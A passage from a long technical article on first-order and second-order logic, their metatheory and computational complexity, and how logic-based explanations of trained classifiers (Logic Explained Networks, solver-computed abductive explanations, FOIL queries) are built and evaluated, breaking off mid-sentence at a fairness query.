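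A set is countable if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as the fractions can but the real numbers can't. According to nLab's *Lindström's theorem*, the downward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem says that a first-order sentence true in some structure is also true in a countable one. The same holds for countable lists of first-order sentences, so no such list can single out the real numbers. The real solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients form a countable set, and they satisfy exactly the same first-order sentences about addition, multiplication and order as all the real numbers do. So if some real values of a model's numerical inputs meet a first-order condition of this kind, then so do some values that a computer can store exactly.

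In 1969 Per Lindström proved that no stronger logic has all these properties. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Characterization theorems for logics* gives two versions of his result. First-order logic is a maximal logic with compactness and the Löwenheim–Skolem property, and it is also a maximal logic with completeness and the Löwenheim–Skolem property. A logic that can express more must therefore either give up Löwenheim–Skolem or give up both of the others. (The theorems assume some ordinary features, such as a word for "not".)

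Some stronger logics keep a complete proof system. One example, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is first-order logic with the added quantifier "there are uncountably many". This logic loses the Löwenheim–Skolem property, since "there are uncountably many objects" is never true in a countable structure. How much Lindström's result favours first-order logic therefore depends on how much one values the Löwenheim–Skolem property. The logician Hao Wang, whom nLab quotes, objected that first-order logic is the one possible logic only "when we in a sense deny the reality to the concept of uncountability".

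The result matters even less for explanations, because tables, texts and graphs are finite. Every finite structure is countable, so Löwenheim–Skolem holds for any logic restricted to finite structures. Compactness fails on finite structures even for first-order logic. Every finite part of the list "at least one object", "at least two objects" and so on is true in some finite structure, but no finite structure satisfies the whole list.

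### Why full second-order logic has no complete proof system

Under full semantics, "for every set" covers every subset of the domain, and "for every relation" covers every relation on it. A single sentence can then express that the domain is infinite: some relation links each object to exactly one object, never links two objects to the same one, and leaves at least one object with nothing linked to it. On the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, linking each number to the next meets these conditions, because no number is linked to 0. No relation can meet them on a finite domain. With ten objects, for example, the links must go to ten different objects, so every object has something linked to it.

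The sentence "there are infinitely many objects" follows from the infinite list "there is at least one object", "there are at least two objects" and so on. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it does not follow from any finite part of the list. Since a proof can use only finitely many premises, no sound proof system can derive the sentence from the list.

A less ambitious system might ignore infinite lists of premises and only prove every sentence that is true in all structures. Arithmetic rules this out too. Three conditions describe the natural numbers with the operation "plus one". Zero is not one more than anything, different numbers have different successors, and induction holds:

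∀X [(X(0) ∧ ∀y (X(y) → X(y + 1))) → ∀y X(y)].

In words, if a set contains 0, and contains y + 1 whenever it contains y, then it contains every member of the domain. The set {0, 1, 2, ...} does both, so the domain has no other members. Any structure that satisfies all three conditions is therefore an exact copy of the natural numbers.

Let N be the conjunction of these conditions and the usual definitions of addition and multiplication. For any arithmetical statement A, the sentence N → A is true in every structure exactly when A is true of the natural numbers. Suppose a computer could list all the second-order sentences that are true in every structure. We could then find out whether A is true by waiting for N → A or N → ¬A to appear, since one of them must. "This program eventually halts" is an arithmetical statement, so we could find out whether any given program halts. Alan Turing proved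 in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. So no computer can produce the list, and second-order logic has no complete proof system, since such a system would produce it.

Full semantics also makes the truth of some sentences depend on unsettled questions in set theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a second-order sentence that is true in some structure exactly when the continuum hypothesis holds, meaning that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute this hypothesis.

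### Henkin's reading of "for every set"

In 1950 Leon Henkin restored completeness by changing what the set and relation variables range over. A Henkin structure has a domain of objects and a specified collection of sets and relations. "There is a set" then means "there is a set in the collection". The collection must contain every set and relation that a formula defines, and must satisfy some versions of the axiom of choice.

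This makes sets a second sort of object. If we write Member(x, X) instead of X(x), a formula that quantifies over sets becomes a first-order formula about objects of two sorts. *Changing a semantics* (2014) uses this translation, with an axiom that sets with the same members are identical, to show that second-order logic has a complete proof system on this kind of reading. The compactness and Löwenheim–Skolem theorems also hold on this reading, by the same translation.

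The drawback is that some sets may be missing from the collection. One example uses the reachability formula from the previous section, "every set that contains s and is closed under following edges also contains t". We can add to it the formulas "no chain of one step leads from s to t", "no chain of two steps leads from s to t" and so on. Any finite number of these formulas are true together in a long enough row of objects, so by compactness all of them are true in some Henkin structure. In that structure, the reachability formula is true although no finite chain leads from s to t, because the collection lacks the set of objects that finite chains from s reach.

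The sentence for infinity fails in a similar way. *HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs about a higher-order logic with functions. From the sentence for infinity, one can derive "there are at least n objects" for every n. But there is a Henkin structure in which all of those sentences are true and the sentence for infinity is false. Its domain is infinite, but none of its functions sends different objects to different objects while missing at least one object.

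Väänänen (2012), however, points out in *Second Order Logic or Set Theory?* that any two copies of the natural numbers within the same Henkin structure match exactly, because this can be proved from the axioms of second-order logic. Copies can differ only if they come from unrelated Henkin structures.

| | First-order logic | Second-order logic, full semantics | Second-order logic, Henkin semantics |
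|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proof system | yes | no | yes |
| Compactness | yes | no | yes |
| Löwenheim–Skolem | yes | no | yes |
| A sentence true in exactly the infinite structures | no | yes | no |
| Axioms that single out the natural numbers | no | yes | no |

The two readings agree on a finite domain. A formula can define any subset of it by listing the members, as in "x is Ana or x is Ben", so the collection has to contain every subset. The choice between them therefore doesn't affect whether a second-order sentence is true of a particular table. It matters only for claims about all structures, including infinite ones.

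The proof assistants Isabelle/HOL, HOL4 and HOL Light, which are programs for writing and checking proofs, all use higher-order logic. According to *Superposition with Lambdas* (Bentkamp, Blanchette and colleagues, 2021), full semantics is commonly considered the foundation of these systems, but the proofs they accept are compatible with both full and Henkin semantics. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (2025) describes Isabelle/HOL as sound and complete under Henkin semantics. So users may have full semantics in mind, but they can prove only statements that are valid under Henkin semantics.

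Any sentence proved under Henkin semantics is also true in all full structures, because every full structure is a Henkin structure. A counterexample needs more care, because it might be a Henkin structure with sets missing. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) noted that this had not been a problem in practice, because the available programs returned only finite counterexamples.

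A prover can also perform well without a guarantee of completeness. Bentkamp and colleagues proved that the method behind their automated prover, Zipperposition, was complete for a fragment of higher-order logic under Henkin semantics. Zipperposition then finished 20 percentage points ahead of its closest rival in a 2020 competition, using extra rules for truth values that may make it incomplete but work better in practice.

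### Checking a formula against a finite structure

Many questions about a trained model can be answered without proving anything about all structures. The bank, for example, has one table or one graph and wants to know whether a sentence is true of it. Data complexity measures how the time or memory needed to evaluate a fixed formula grows with the size of the structure.

A computer can check a first-order formula by trying every object for every variable. The sentence "some refused applicant is guarantor for an approved one" has two variables, so there are 16 pairs to try for 4 applicants and a million for 1,000. For any given formula, the number of combinations is a fixed power of the number of objects.

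Parallel hardware can evaluate a first-order formula faster by using a circuit. A "there is" quantifier becomes an OR gate with one input for each object, and a "for every" quantifier becomes an AND gate. The number of layers depends only on the formula, so a larger table needs more gates per layer but no more layers. AC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows polynomially with the size of the input. *Machine Learning with Guarantees using Descriptive Complexity and SMT Solvers* (2016) notes that first-order formulas with additional numeric predicates express exactly the properties in the uniform version of AC0, in which a simple rule generates the circuit for each input size. *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026) observes that first-order logic is also the core of the database query language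 SQL.

Set quantifiers can make evaluation much more expensive. Suppose the bank wants to divide its applications among three reviewers so that no reviewer handles both a guarantor's application and that of the person they guarantee. With E for the guarantor relation, this is possible exactly when

∃X ∃Y ∃Z [∀x (X(x) ∨ Y(x) ∨ Z(x)) ∧ ∀x ∀y (E(x, y) → ¬((X(x) ∧ X(y)) ∨ (Y(x) ∧ Y(y)) ∨ (Z(x) ∧ Z(y))))].

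This is the problem of colouring a graph with three colours so that neighbours always differ. Four applicants allow 81 assignments, and 100 applicants allow about 5 × 10^47. There are better methods than trying them all, but the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and a polynomial-time method for an NP-complete problem would give one for everything in NP. So even one fixed sentence of monadic second-order logic (MSO) can be as hard to evaluate as any problem in NP. Evaluation is much easier on some types of structure: a computer can evaluate a fixed MSO sentence in one pass over a string, and Bruno Courcelle proved in 1990 that linear time is enough on graphs that are sufficiently similar to trees.

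Ronald Fagin proved more generally in his PhD thesis that a property of finite structures is in NP exactly when a sentence of existential second-order logic expresses it. Such a sentence begins with quantifiers of the form "there is a set" or "there is a relation", followed by a first-order part.

One direction is easy, because a proposed solution consists of particular sets and relations, and a computer can check the first-order part in polynomial time. The proof of the other direction uses a record of the whole run of a program that checks a solution, with one row for each step and one column for each memory cell. The number of rows and columns is polynomial in the number of objects, so tuples of objects can label every position in this grid, and relation variables can record its contents. The first-order part expresses that the first row contains the input, each row follows from the one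 before, and the program finally accepts. The formula also needs an order on the objects, but it can begin with "there is an order". The translation of automata into MSO used the same idea, with sets to record the states.

*Advances in Algorithmic Meta Theorems* (2024) and *Complexity of Evaluating GQL Queries* (2024) give corresponding results for other logics.

| Logic | Cost of evaluating a fixed formula on a finite structure |
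|---|---|
| First-order logic | AC0 |
| First-order logic with a reachability operator | NL: a nondeterministic program needs memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input |
| First-order logic with a least fixed-point operator | polynomial time |
| Monadic second-order logic | one pass on strings, but NP-complete on graphs for some formulas |
| Existential second-order logic | NP |
| Full second-order logic | the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP by alternating "there is" and "for every" |

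The reachability and fixed-point operators add some of what first-order logic lacks, and evaluation still takes only polynomial time.

But first-order formulas are easy to evaluate only under two assumptions. The first is that the formula stays fixed. If it can grow too, the problem is PSPACE-complete even when the domain has only two objects. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and it contains all of NP. The second assumption is that someone can write the structure out in full. For explanation queries, the domain consists of partial inputs, and a model with 21 yes/no features has 3^21 of them, about 10.5 billion. Evaluation time that is short for a domain of that size can still be very long relative to the size of the model.

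### Where first-order logic is hard too

A complete proof system lets a computer confirm that a sentence follows from some premises. If the sentence does not follow, the search for a proof may run forever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all structures.

A single two-place predicate such as Guarantor is enough to cause this problem. The question is decidable with only one-place predicates, such as Steady and Missed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leopold Löwenheim showed in 1915 that this is true even for monadic second-order logic. So second-order questions about the columns of the loan table are decidable, even though first-order questions about guarantors are not.

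First-order logic also loses its complete proof system if only finite structures matter. At every bank with finitely many applicants, this claim is true: if every applicant is guarantor for exactly one applicant, and nobody has two guarantors, then everybody has a guarantor. It would be false at a bank with applicants 0, 1, 2 and so on forever, each the guarantor for the next, because applicant 0 would have no guarantor. Since the claim is not true in all structures, no sound first-order proof system can prove it.

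Adding more axioms cannot solve this in general. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a first-order sentence is true in some finite structure. For any program, one can write a first-order sentence that describes a complete run from start to halt, so that the sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when the program halts. If a computer could list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure, we could test any sentence by running this list alongside a search for a finite counterexample. One of the two would always give an answer, which contradicts Trakhtenbrot's theorem. So over finite structures, a computer can find every counterexample but cannot prove every truth, whereas over all structures, it can prove every truth but cannot find every counterexample.

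By contrast, MSO on strings is decidable. We turn the sentence into an automaton and check whether the automaton accepts any string. But the automaton can be very large. The step for "not" works only if each state has exactly one next state for each letter, and the step for ∃X can leave a state with several. Restoring a single next state can turn k states into 2^k. If a formula alternates "there is a set" and "not", this can happen repeatedly. Starting from 2 states, the number of states could grow to 4, 16, 65,536 and then 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits.

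Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1974 that no method can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case. His result also holds for first-order sentences about strings, so giving up set quantifiers does not remove the problem.

Solvers work well on much smaller fragments, such as propositional logic and quantifier-free linear arithmetic. Propositional logic has no quantifiers and only combines yes/no statements with "and", "or" and "not". Quantifier-free linear arithmetic also allows conditions such as "three times income minus twice debt is at least 60". Deciding whether some values satisfy a formula is NP-complete in both, but solvers handle many large practical cases. To check that a steady income and no missed payments guarantee approval, one asks a solver to find an applicant with both features whom the model rejects. If none exists, the guarantee holds. Solvers also compute explanations from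 such queries.

These fragments do not match the division between first-order and second-order logic. For the four loan applicants, the sentence about three reviewers becomes a propositional formula with 12 yes/no variables, one for each pair of applicant and reviewer. A variable for a two-place relation becomes 16 yes/no variables, one for each ordered pair of applicants. A solver can therefore evaluate an existential second-order sentence on a given finite structure by searching for suitable sets and relations. Sentences in which "there is" is followed by "for every" are harder to evaluate, as in "there are five features whose values guarantee the output, however the other features vary". A solver can test any given set of five features with one query, but there may be a great many such sets.

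## What first-order explanations of trained models contain

Researchers often call their explanations of trained models first-order, but most of these explanations use very little of first-order logic. They have one quantifier, "for every input", followed by a rule that contains no quantifiers. The rule combines features of a single case, as in "steady income and no missed payments", and never relates that case to another. Some newer methods learn rules with a second quantifier, which can express things that no combination of one case's features can.

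### Reading a formula off a network

*Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) trains neural networks whose inputs are named concepts, each scored between 0 and 1. The concepts can be columns of a table or the outputs of another network that recognises, say, whether a bird has a hooked bill. After training, the method turns the network into a formula in four steps.

1. Drop the concepts that matter least to the output, judging by the network's weights.
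2. Run a set of inputs through the network and round every concept score and every output to yes or no.
3. For each combination of concepts with the output "yes", join the concepts with "and", writing "not" before the absent ones.
4. Join these combinations with "or" and simplify, leaving out rare combinations if the formula becomes too long.

Suppose a network has learned the decisions in the loan table, and step 1 keeps only Steady and Missed. Ana and Ben then share the only combination with the output "yes", so the method returns Steady(x) ∧ ¬Missed(x). Nobody in the table has both missed payments and no steady income. The formula still rejects that combination, although nobody has checked the network's output for it.

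Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, changed the first step so that the network learns to rely on few concepts. They add up the absolute values of the weights leaving each concept and convert the totals into shares α₁, ..., αₖ that sum to 1. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ · H(α), where H(α) = −Σ αⱼ log αⱼ.

The entropy H(α) is 0 when one concept has the whole share and largest when all shares are equal (about 1.39 for four concepts). A larger λ therefore pushes the network towards fewer concepts. The method keeps concepts whose share is at least half the largest share.

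Both papers used the same four datasets. MIMIC-II contains intensive-care records, from which the network predicts whether a patient survives. V-Dem contains indicators of democracy for 202 countries, MNIST contains handwritten digits that the network classifies as odd or even, and CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species. Fidelity is the percentage of unseen inputs on which the formula agrees with the network. The first three columns of results are for the µ network, which Ciravegna and colleagues found the most attractive version overall.

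| Dataset | µ network: accuracy | µ network: fidelity | µ network: terms in formula | Entropy version: accuracy | Entropy version: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 80.0% | 88.4% | 15.8 | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| V-Dem | 90.4% | 94.7% | 9.1 | 94.5% | 90.9% |
| MNIST odd/even | 99.8% | 99.8% | 80.5 | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| CUB | 92.2% | 95.2% | 14.7 | 93.0% | 99.9% |

Decision trees for the same tasks gave formulas of 30 to 67 terms on average, so the µ network's formulas were shorter on every dataset except the digits. But on three of the four datasets, the µ network's formulas were less accurate than the network. The gap was widest on MIMIC-II, where the network was 80.0% accurate and its formulas 71.8%. On CUB, the formulas were slightly more accurate, at 93.7% against the network's 92.2%.

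### One "for every" in front

For the digits, one of the extracted explanations is

∀c (Even(c) ↔ (¬One(c) ∧ ¬Three(c) ∧ ¬Five(c) ∧ ¬Seven(c) ∧ ¬Nine(c))).

Every predicate applies to the same variable c, which stands for the concepts of one image. We can therefore delete the variable and the quantifier without losing anything, as Ciravegna and colleagues do when they print their rules. This leaves a formula of propositional logic, and evaluating the full sentence means checking that formula once for each input. But if we deleted the variables from "some refused applicant is guarantor for an approved one", it would no longer be clear who guarantees whose loan.

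A second quantifier could give a definition of "even" that works for every whole number, whereas the list of odd digits works for only ten. A whole number x is even if there is a whole number y such that y + y = x. But this definition needs a domain of numbers and an addition operation, and the network's concepts provide neither.

The outer quantifier affects whether an explanation is true. Under one of the best rules Ciravegna and colleagues list for MIMIC-II, a patient dies if and only if the patient has had a stroke, is old and has no atrial fibrillation. Taken literally, this implies that nobody dies without having had a stroke. A fidelity of 88.4% means that the formula and the network disagree on roughly one patient in nine. A single disagreement makes a "for every" sentence false, so these explanations are approximations, although they are written as universal laws.

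Rounding causes some of the disagreement. If two applicants differ only in their scores for "steady income", 0.51 and 0.99, and both scores are rounded to "yes", the network may still approve one applicant and refuse the other. No formula about the rounded concepts can then match both decisions. Barbiero and colleagues suggest splitting such a concept into finer ones. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) instead uses networks that correspond to formulas of Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1. If every neuron meets a certain condition, the formula matches the network exactly. Otherwise, the method measures how much they differ.

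One can also extract a rule first and check it afterwards. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) considers rules of the form "if the input satisfies φ, then the output satisfies ψ". Deciding whether such a rule holds for every input is co-NP-complete for networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A counterexample is easy to confirm, but no known polynomial-time method always finds one or shows that none exists.

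### Rules that relate one object to another

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who shows paper wins only if the opponent shows rock, so a classifier that considers one player at a time cannot learn who wins. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models*, added variables for other objects. Leaving out some redundant conditions, their learned rule for winning is

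∀v (∃u (Paper(v) ∧ Rock(u)) → Wins(v)).

The quantifier "there is" comes from the model taking the maximum of several predictions. For example, to predict whether Abe is Bart's grandparent, the model uses a template supplied by the researchers, with an extra variable u, that specifies Parent(Abe, u) and Parent(u, Bart) as inputs. If the domain is Abe, Homer, Bart and Lisa, the model makes one prediction for each of the four possible values of u. Only Homer makes both inputs true. The model outputs the largest prediction, so the answer is "yes" if at least one value of u works, which is the truth condition of "there is".

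The paper writes the general form of its explanations as ∀v ∃u φ(v, u) → p(v), without brackets to show how far ∃u reaches. If ∃u covered the whole implication, the sentence would be nearly trivial, because any u for which φ fails would make the implication true. For example, Lisa is not Bart's parent, so choosing her as u would make the implication true for Abe and Bart whether or not they were related. The model computes ∀v ((∃u φ(v, u)) → p(v)), where ∃u applies only to the "if" part.

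Adding the second quantifier greatly improved performance. On rock-paper-scissors, the comparable classifier without it scored 64.5% and the relational version scored 98.8%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. On a task about whether disks in a Tower of Hanoi are in the right position, the scores were 54.6% without it and almost 100% with it.

Barbiero and colleagues also tested a "flat" propositional model, which made each prediction from the complete list of facts about all the objects, with a separate symbol for every fact. It scored 82.9% on the Tower of Hanoi, ran out of time on the larger datasets and could not handle a tower with an extra disk. The relational models trained on three-disk towers still scored about 85% on seven-disk towers. A rule with quantifiers applies unchanged when the number of objects grows, but a propositional formula has no symbols for the added objects.

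In this method, people choose the template, including the number of extra variables, and training only fills it in. More recent work relaxes this requirement. *ANDRE* (2026) learned the grandparent rule without a template, from synthetic data generated with that rule. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) learns rules from images and uses placeholders for predicates when the training data define no relations. A placeholder looks like the relation variable R of second-order logic, but the finished rule concerns only the relation the network has learned for it, not all possible relations.

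*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) extracted formulas for relations on graphs. One of its circuits decides whether a path of at most six edges leads from one object to another, by combining circuits it had already learned for at most two and at most four edges. In logical form, this could be

∃z (Within2(x, z) ∧ Within4(z, y)).

The circuit combined the two relations in the opposite order from the target definition, but the order makes no difference because any path of up to six edges can be split either way. The paper proves that the extracted formula and the target agree on every finite graph in the intended domain, so this "for every" claim about a learned circuit is a theorem. The six-edge limit is important because no first-order formula expresses reachability without a limit on path length. Training was unreliable, succeeding in 74 of 100 attempts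 on the main tasks and 22 of 40 on auxiliary ones.

Quantifiers also guard against explanations that list cases. The benchmark *INDUCTION* (2026) gives a system several finite structures in which some objects carry a label, and asks for one first-order formula that picks out the labelled objects in all of them. A system can sometimes fit the labels with a long formula that exploits accidents of the particular structures. The benchmark therefore records the size of each formula and how deeply its quantifiers nest. It explains given labels, however, and not the decisions of a trained model. (Many graph neural networks do make decisions that depend on an object's neighbours, so rules of this kind suit them.)

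### Computing an abductive explanation

Methods that use a solver avoid the problem of fidelity, since they accept an explanation only after proving that it holds for every input. Usually they explain one decision at a time. An abductive explanation, as Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, define it, is a set of feature values from the input that meets two conditions:

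- Every input with these values gets the same output from the model, whatever its other values are.
- No smaller set contained in it has this property.

A set that meets the first condition is called sufficient. To find an abductive explanation, the algorithm starts with all the feature values, which are trivially sufficient, and goes through the features one at a time. For each, it uses a solver to check whether the model's output could change if that feature were free to vary along with those already dropped. The algorithm keeps the feature if the solver finds a counterexample and permanently drops it if the solver proves that none exists.

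Suppose a model has three yes/no features, a, b and c, and approves an applicant if 2a + b + c is at least 3. The input (1, 1, 1) scores 4, so the model approves it. We test c first, then b, then a.

| Feature tested | Values still fixed | Lowest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | a = 1, b = 1 | 3 | drop c |
| b | a = 1 | 2 | keep b |
| a | b = 1 | 1 | keep a |

Once the algorithm has dropped c, it can drop neither a nor b, so the explanation is {a = 1, b = 1}. If it tests b before c, it drops b and has to keep c, and the explanation becomes {a = 1, c = 1}. Both are correct abductive explanations of the same decision, so an applicant who receives the first one should not conclude that c is irrelevant to the model.

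For the first row of the table, the solver looks for values of a, b and c that satisfy

a = 1 ∧ b = 1 ∧ 2a + b + c < 3.

This formula has no quantifier. The "for every" comes from the solver's answer, because if no values satisfy the formula, then every input with a = 1 and b = 1 gets approval.

The same approach works for numerical features. Chagas and colleagues use quantifier-free linear arithmetic over the real numbers to explain gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees and choose a class by the sign of the total. Each path through a tree becomes an "if ... then" formula, such as "if age is at least 30 and income is below 50,000, then this tree outputs 1". One more formula expresses that the total is positive or negative.

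*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* also encodes linear classifiers and neural networks. For a linear classifier, each test is a linear programming problem, so a computer can find an abductive explanation in polynomial time. A neural network needs an extra yes/no variable for each ReLU neuron to record whether its output is zero, which makes the tests much harder in the worst case.

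Here the variables range over real numbers, so the formulas are first-order, but adding more quantifiers would not let them express anything new. Linear real arithmetic has quantifier elimination, so every formula with quantifiers is equivalent to one without. For example, "there is a debt of zero or more for which three times income minus twice debt is at least 60" is equivalent to "income is at least 20", since zero debt is the most favourable case. Quantifiers can make such formulas shorter, but they do not let them refer to other applicants, whereas the variable u in the relational rules does.

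### Who checks the sets of features

The second condition on an abductive explanation E is that for every proper subset S of E, some input agrees with the original on S but gets a different output. If features are the objects in the domain, "for every proper subset" is a second-order quantifier, but the formulas given to the solver contain no set variables.

The algorithm handles the sets of features instead, choosing one set at each step and writing its values into the formula as separate conditions. An explanation with 13 features has 8,191 proper subsets, but 13 tests, each dropping a single feature, are enough to show that no proper subset is sufficient. This works because fixing fewer values allows more inputs. If the algorithm kept feature b because there was a counterexample without it, that counterexample still works after other features are dropped. Any subset of the explanation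 that leaves out b is therefore insufficient too.

Chagas and colleagues prove this for a more general kind of explanation that also guarantees a minimum level of confidence. The algorithm therefore needs only one test per feature. A dataset with 57 features takes 57 tests, although the features have about 1.4 × 10^17 subsets.

The finished formula, "if a = 1 and b = 1, then approve", means only that the two values are enough. To know that both are needed, a reader has to trust the algorithm or repeat its tests. Even "for every input" implicitly quantifies over sets, because an input with yes/no features corresponds to the set of features whose value is "yes". For example, (1, 0, 1) corresponds to {a, c}. With three features, we can use three separate variables instead of sets. But a single definition of "sufficient" for models with any number of features would have to quantify over sets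 of features or treat inputs as objects, as explanation queries do.

Testing features one at a time can also miss the smallest explanation. Suppose a model approves anyone who has feature a, or both b and c, and an applicant has all three. If the algorithm tests a first, it drops a and returns {b, c}. Neither feature can then be dropped, but {a} is also sufficient and is smaller. Finding the smallest explanation requires comparing sets that do not contain one another.

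### What the guarantees cover

Chagas and colleagues computed abductive explanations for boosted trees on four datasets, using 100 inputs from each class. The model's confidence in a positive decision ranges from 0.5 to 1. The last column gives the model's lowest confidence across all possible inputs covered by the explanation, averaged over the positive decisions.

| Dataset | Features | Features in explanation, negative decisions | Features in explanation, positive decisions | Confidence in the positive decisions | Confidence guaranteed by the explanation |
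|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 10 | 6.48 | 3.52 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Adult | 14 | 7.35 | 4.86 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 3.30 or fewer | 3.30 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Spambase | 57 | 12.45 | 13.25 | 0.92 | 0.52 |

On the Mushroom dataset, the explanations of negative decisions averaged 3.21 features. The explanations are short relative to the number of features, but they guarantee only the predicted class, not the model's confidence. In one case from the Adult dataset, the model was 98% confident, and the explanation consisted of 5 of the 14 feature values, including an age of exactly 28. Another input with the same five values could get the same decision with only 51% confidence.

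Chagas and colleagues then required explanations to preserve part of the original score. With the strictest requirement, 75% of the score, the guaranteed confidence for positive decisions on Spambase rose from 0.52 to 0.89, and the explanations grew from 13.25 features to 19.12. For 1% to 34% of the inputs, depending on the dataset and class, the algorithm found an explanation of the same length with a stronger guarantee.

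Exact values such as "age 28" also make an explanation narrow. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* widens each value in an abductive explanation into a range, using a solver to find how far the value can move before the output changes. The paper's first method widens one feature at a time as far as possible, which can leave no room to widen the others, so the second method first widens every feature part of the way. For one iris flower, the first method's explanation covered 8 flowers in the dataset and the second method's covered 13.

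The gains were much smaller with many features. On the five datasets with 13 or more features, the average explanation of a small neural network's decision covered between 1.00 and 1.07 records, so it usually applied to nothing in the data except the case it explained. These explanations' "for every" claims are true, unlike those in the formulas from Logic Explained Networks, but they cover hardly any actual cases. Computing them took less than 0.15 seconds on average for linear classifiers and up to about 5 seconds for the networks, which had at most 34 hidden neurons.

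### Can people read the formulas?

Both 2021 papers treat short formulas as readable. Ciravegna and colleagues estimated the effort of reading a formula by counting its terms. Barbiero and colleagues put the limit for laypeople at about nine terms, citing research on working memory that was not about reading logical formulas. On average, the µ network's formulas exceeded this limit for every dataset except V-Dem.

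In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge whether an agent that obeyed a given logical specification would stay safe and complete its task in a simulated game of capture the flag. The participants were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to accept specifications, so they did worse on the invalid ones. Those who already knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

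Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on this with teaching exercises, in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. Accuracy averaged 65% and did not differ significantly between people who did the exercises, people who did them with feedback and people who did no exercises.

These specifications were in signal temporal logic, which describes how quantities change over time, and they are harder to read than "steady income and no missed payments". Judging everything a rule allows is also harder than applying it to one applicant. But a regulator who wants to know whether a bank's rule could ever lead to an unlawful refusal has to judge everything the rule allows, and even people with relevant training were poor at this in these experiments.

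In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of "if ... then" rules, which are closer to the formulas in this field, and made the rules complicated in different ways. Newly defined concepts slowed people down more than repeated features did. So a bank that shortens its formula with a new term such as "sound record" makes its customers learn a definition before they can use the rule.

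## Asking a classifier for its smallest explanation

An algorithm that tests features one at a time can return an explanation with two features when one would have been enough, so anyone who wants the shortest explanation has to ask for it specifically. FOIL, the query language that *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* proposed in 2021, can express many questions about a classifier with yes/no features, but no FOIL formula defines the shortest explanation. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues, 2023) proved this and introduced richer languages for decision trees. In 2026, Arenas and colleagues extended the approach to other kinds of model.

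### Sets of feature values as objects

FOIL is first-order logic over partial inputs, which may leave some features without a value. A model with n binary features has 3^n partial inputs. The two basic predicates are Pos, which is true of the complete inputs that the model accepts, and ⊆, which is true when one partial input is part of another.

A partial input is a set of feature values, so FOIL's first-order quantifiers already range over sets. A single partial input can represent a regulator's list of features by having values for exactly the features on the list. Representing that list required a third-order variable when the objects were applicants.

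Set theory goes much further. Its language is first-order, but it quantifies over sets, sets of sets and so on without end. *Second order logic and Set Theory Redux* (2026) argues that second-order logic is weaker than set theory, even though its language is higher-order. We can therefore infer little about a formula's strength from its order until we know what the domain contains.

### Sufficient and subset-minimal explanations

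Suppose the bank's model now has four features, in this order: steady income, home ownership, a clean payment record and a guarantor. It approves applicants who have a steady income and either own a home or have both a clean record and a guarantor. Of the 81 partial inputs, 16 are complete.

To explain a decision in FOIL, we first need a formula for "y is sufficient to explain x". A partial input is complete if nothing extends it:

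Full(x) := ∀y (x ⊆ y → y ⊆ x).

As before, AllPos(y) means that the model accepts every completion of y. AllNeg(y) means that the model rejects every completion. Then

Sufficient(x, y) := Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ (Pos(x) → AllPos(y)) ∧ (¬Pos(x) → AllNeg(y)).

An abductive explanation is a sufficient one from which no value can be dropped. Writing z ⊂ y when z is part of y but not equal to it, we get

Abductive(x, y) := Sufficient(x, y) ∧ ∀z (z ⊂ y → ¬Sufficient(x, z)).

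Let x be the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1), whom the model approves. This input has 16 parts, five of which are sufficient. The table shows those five and three others.

| y | Completions that the model accepts | Sufficient(x, y) | Abductive(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 of 1 | true | false |
| (1, 1, 1, –) | 2 of 2 | true | false |
| (1, 1, –, 1) | 2 of 2 | true | false |
| (1, –, 1, 1) | 2 of 2 | true | true |
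| (1, 1, –, –) | 4 of 4 | true | true |
| (1, –, 1, –) | 3 of 4 | false | false |
| (1, –, –, –) | 5 of 8 | false | false |
| (–, 1, 1, 1) | 1 of 2 | false | false |

The four-feature example that Arenas and colleagues use has two abductive explanations, (1, 1, –, –) and (1, –, 1, 1). The first has two values and the second has three, but neither is part of the other. The formula compares an explanation only with its parts, so it accepts both.

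FOIL can also express questions about fairness. The 2021 paper calls a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as age or gender, would reverse it. The query takes two extra partial inputs, u and v, which have the values 0 and 1 respectively for every unprotected feature and no value for the protected ones:

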